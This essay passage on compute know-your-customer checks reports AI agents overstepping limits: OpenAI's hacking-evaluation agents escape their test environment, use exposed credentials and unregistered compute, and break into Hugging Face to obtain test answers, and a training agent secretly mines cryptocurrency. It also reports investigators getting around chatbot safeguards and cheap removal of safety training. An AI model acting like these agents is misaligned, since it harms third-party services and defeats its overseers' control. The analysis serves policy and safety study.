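Something close to this happened in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had used exposed login details to enter four accounts at four different services, relaying traffic through one and storing data in another. The agents also ran code on the servers of Modal Labs, a New York compute provider, without signing up. Modal's chief technology officer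 told Nolan (2026) that a customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet. Even a perfect check of that customer's identity would not have kept the agents out.

OpenAI had a better chance to stop the agents than Modal did. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents inside OpenAI's network on June 27, almost two weeks before the escape, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

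These agents at least had a lawful company behind them, and the agents were looking for test answers, not computing power for copies of themselves. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports another case from 2026, in which an agent called ROME began mining cryptocurrency without permission while a team affiliated with Alibaba was training it. ROME used chips that the team had already given it, so no provider had a new customer to check.

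An AI agent could also try to open its own account. In April 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading models were good at using compute providers' websites but failed completely at a simulated identity check. AISI's *RepliBench* predicted that they would soon do much better because image generation was improving, so the result is weak evidence that agents would still fail at the end of 2026. Some sellers don't check identity at all. Bankless describes Conway Cloud, a marketplace where AI agents can pay for servers in cryptocurrency with no account and no human registration.

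*SoK* (2026) points out that existing KYC rules assume the account holder is human. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore proposes "Know Your Agent" checks, in which a firm would establish which legal person is behind an agent, how much the agent may spend and how to revoke its authority. This could work well for agents that companies use openly, but an agent on a hijacked account might still pass the identity part of the check because the legal person behind the account is real.

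## Terrorist groups and lone attackers

Terrorists seem like the actors a customer check should constrain most. No terrorist group makes chips, and most have far less money than an AI lab. Unlike a Chinese data center, they have no government to shield their suppliers, and anyone in the United States who knowingly supplies a group on the State Department's terrorist list commits a crime. Officials wanted cloud companies to keep these groups out. In a remark quoted by GZERO Media, Gina Raimondo put "non-state actors" ahead of China when discussing the January 2024 proposal.

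The argument holds for a group that wants to train a large model, but there is no public sign that any terrorist group has tried to. Terrorists have used AI only in ways that require no more than a chatbot account.

### Training, adapting and running a model

Training a frontier model would expose a terrorist group to every check discussed so far. At 2026 rental prices, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million and takes roughly 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 90 days. Islamic State could perhaps have paid that much around 2015, when it taxed millions of people, sold oil and probably took in over $1 billion a year. It would also have needed engineers, data and a provider that didn't check its customers' identities.

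Adapting an open-weight model is far cheaper. Further training of a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens would cost about $6,000 in chip time. Removing a model's safety training can cost even less. Adam Hadley, who runs the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that researchers largely removed it from a model of that size in 2023 for under $200. At 2026 rents, $200 pays for one GB300 chip for 40 hours, while the November 2026 rule starts at about 300 of these chips.

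A good home computer can run a small model without any provider, but the largest open models don't fit on one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. One server with eight B300 chips has enough memory to hold them. Renting that server would cost about $29,000 a month at $5 per chip-hour, and buying one would cost roughly half a million dollars. Hadley calls the model's size a logistics barrier rather than a safety property, and it is a small barrier for a group with money.

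The table compares these aims with four thresholds: the 2023 executive order's 10^26 FLOP, the GPT-4 level that Egan and Heim suggested (about 2 × 10^25 FLOP), the November rule's 12 million TPP, and the 2023 order's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for biological models. Costs assume GB300s at 40% utilisation, except for Kimi K3.

| Aim | FLOP | Chip rental | Thresholds reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier-scale model | 10^26 or more | $140 million or more | All |
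| Train a large biological model | 1 to 2 × 10^24 | $1.5 to 3 million | The biological limit |
| Run Kimi K3 for a month | At most 2 × 10^22 | $29,000 | None |
| Adapt a 70-billion-parameter model | 4.2 × 10^21 | $6,000 | None |

### Biological models need little compute

Egan and Heim conceded in 2023 that their scheme would miss dangerous models that take little compute to train, and suggested other safeguards for such models, such as intelligence monitoring of particular actors. Figures published since then support the concession. Training ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*). The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9 trillion nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) from a wide range of organisms, which took about 2.2 ×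 10^24 FLOP by the usual approximation. NVIDIA says the run used 2,048 H100s, but 760 of them, the most that fit under the November threshold, could have done it in about 12 weeks.

These are among the largest biological models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 biological models and finds that training compute ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP among those whose developers report enough to estimate it. The largest runs use about a hundredth of the compute used to train frontier language models. Epoch AI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs in the high millions of dollars, several times the figure in the table. Epoch AI's estimate is probably more realistic, since Arcee's chips cost about $8 million for a run of similar size.

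The special limit in President Biden's order would have covered both ESM3 and Evo 2. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes it as a reporting threshold, so developers would have had to report to the government but could still have gone ahead. The limit ended when President Trump revoked the order. The European Union's AI Act also largely misses these models, because the European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language. Qureshi and colleagues point out that ESM3 exceeds the compute threshold but generates proteins rather than language.

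Still, a compute threshold probably wouldn't do much about biological misuse. Epoch AI thinks progress in biological models depends more on data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. About a fifth of the models in its database are adaptations of existing ones. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says some of these tools could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible, rather than lower the skill an attack requires. A biological model would therefore be most useful to a group that already had capable biologists, and few terrorist groups do.

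### What terrorists have done with AI

The best evidence on an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University, who interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. They said both main factions used commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, for help with weapons, planning and reviewing past attacks. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both factions set up special units to question the chatbots and pass the answers to commanders. According to ASIS International, Islamic State operatives gave the organisation's West African branch encrypted laptops, paid subscriptions and training.

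These fighters were customers of the chatbot companies and never dealt with a compute provider. Even an identity check by those companies might not have revealed much, because contacts outside Nigeria helped the units manage their accounts. When a company blocked one account, the units moved to another. DW reports that extremists elsewhere share the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, so the name on an account may belong to only one of its users.

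Lone attackers have used the same services. ICCT, a research centre in The Hague, counts at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, in *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*. Hadley's organisation counts more than 30 plots and attacks worldwide in which AI was an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT for research before one of these, the explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

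A person with no record can pass an identity check under their own name. The serving US Army soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on January 1, 2025 had used ChatGPT to prepare, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). The suspected gunman in the Florida State University shooting allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT, according to an article on the House Homeland Security Committee's website. Neither man would have needed a false name or a stolen account, and neither would have matched a sanctions list.

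The AI company has a better chance of noticing such people because it can read what they ask. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that the company blocked these chats although no law required it to.

### How much the help matters

The counts of plots are weak evidence of how much AI contributed. The study that The Algemeiner describes counts the New Orleans attacker, who killed 14 people on the same day as the Las Vegas explosion, because he used Meta's smart glasses. He might have used any small camera instead. Juelich's interviewees described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks, but she does not measure the improvement or claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI. Her interviewees were also recalling events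 from months or years earlier.

Tests of chatbots strongly suggest that a determined user can get help planning an attack. In spring 2026, investigators for the US Government Accountability Office got attack plans from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in under 12 hours each. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) says that the safeguards reacted every time but the investigators always got around them. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, most of them open-weight, and judged that about a third of nearly 2,500 answers gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary search provides. It asked each question only once, so a persistent user might get more help. In a later round of its tests, three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

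An attacker with a plan for a biological weapon is still far from being able to build one. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without them, but that gains in physical laboratories were limited. The accuracy figure comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested only 10 people without a scientific background and 47 with one.

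The laboratory evidence is stronger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Half could use the best models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions, and half had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group got further on most tasks. In a pooled analysis, it did an estimated 1.4 times as well as the internet-only group, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

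This result may already be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, 2026) also warn against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience for protection.

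Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier, but not to transform terrorism suddenly. This is consistent with the record so far, since AI has helped people plan conventional attacks. There is much less evidence on mass-casualty weapons, and nearly all of it concerns models less capable than the newest ones.

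None of this help depended on how much compute the user had. The novices in the laboratory trial accessed the world's best models from Chromebooks, which are cheap laptops.

### Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, is a good test of which shortages hold terrorists back, because it had most of what they usually lack. It had its own laboratories, assets probably worth several hundred million dollars, and thousands of followers, including trained chemists and biologists. The subway attack killed 13 people within about a year and injured thousands. The sect had also spent years trying to make biological weapons, but as far as anyone knows, those efforts harmed nobody.

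Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo for a study that CNAS published in 2011. In their account, the sect struggled to turn published science into working weapons and to spread what it made. It had enough money to keep going after repeated failures, but it mainly lacked practical skill and good judgement about what would work.

Advice from a chatbot might have helped Aum where money had not. The chatbot could have caught some errors in the sect's plans, though the laboratory trial suggests that a model from 2025 would also have added some. Aum could have obtained this advice with a subscription or one rented server, without training a model.

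Aum could probably have afforded a 10^26 FLOP run at 2026 prices, which makes it one of the few terrorist groups for which a check on large orders could matter. But it would have had a good chance of passing the check. It was a legally registered religious organisation, and it owned a computer retailer with an ordinary reason to order hardware. The United States did not put it on its terrorist list until 1997, two years after the subway attack.

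### The developer's decision to publish

A computing provider's know-your-customer check has little effect on the use of a model that anyone can download. The last chance to withhold a dangerous ability from everyone is before the developer publishes the model's trained parameters. Hadley contrasts this with closed models, which run in one place under one operator, so a government can have the company withdraw access. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

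In October 2026, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, before publishing the model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Everyone who downloads the model gets the weaker version, including people no provider would ever check, and Moonshot didn't have to identify any of them.

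But the reduction was small. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. A model that is good at programming will be fairly good at hacking no matter what training data its developer leaves out. Epoch AI also notes in its report on biological models that if a developer leaves out dangerous data but publishes the parameters, someone else can restore the ability by training the model further. This takes suitable data and some skill, so it would deter a lone attacker more than an intelligence service. And Moonshot can't recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

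A developer can also test a model before deciding whether to publish it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3 did in planning to recreate a dangerous virus. The company concluded that neither model gave material help, but acknowledged that the trial was too small for statistical significance.

The comparison with Kimi K3 is reasonable, because a new model adds little danger if an equally helpful one is already public. But it also lets the least careful developer set the standard. If Moonshot published a model that really did help novices, the next company could publish an equally helpful one and truthfully report no added risk.

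Compute KYC could support such decisions indirectly. If a government required safety tests before publication, compute providers could tell it which customers were training models large enough to need testing. That would work for Reflection or Arcee if they rented their chips, but much less well for a Chinese lab training on chips in China.

### Lower thresholds and checks on running models

A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP would apply the check to anyone who used about 13 GB300s for 90 days, which costs roughly $140,000. That would cover the developers of the largest biological models, along with Arcee, Marin and many start-ups and university groups that pose no particular danger.

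The government could limit the burden by applying the lower figure only to biology, as the 2023 order did. But a provider would have to take the customer's word for what the model was being trained on, so the lower figure would cover honest laboratories but not a terrorist who said he was training a chatbot.

Even a threshold of 10^23 FLOP is about 24 times the computing used for the $6,000 adaptation in the table. To catch the $200 job, providers would have to check everyone who rents a single chip for two days. At the Commerce Department's estimate of $39 a check, this would add about a fifth to the customer's bill. Egan and Heim rejected a threshold low enough to cover all AI models because it would burden the whole industry and produce too much information to be useful.

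Checks by companies that run models for others look more promising. Hadley fears that someone in a permissive country could take a frontier open model, strip its safeguards and offer it as a hosted service to anyone with an account. A lone attacker could then use a model far too big for a home computer. Hadley wants companies that run open models to carry out proportionate checks on customers who use stripped models at scale. A company that loads the model itself is better placed to do this than an ordinary compute provider, because it knows which model it is running.

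A compute provider might also notice a hosted service of this kind, since serving thousands of users takes many more chips than serving one cell. The provider would then have to ask what the customer was running and find a way to verify the answer. Customers would have somewhat less privacy, which is one of the main reasons they choose open models. The provider would also need to tell criminals apart from safety researchers, who run stripped models too.

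The check would not help much against a group that wanted a model only for its own use. The group's order for one server would look like orders from many small businesses, and a front company with a website and a bank account could probably place it.
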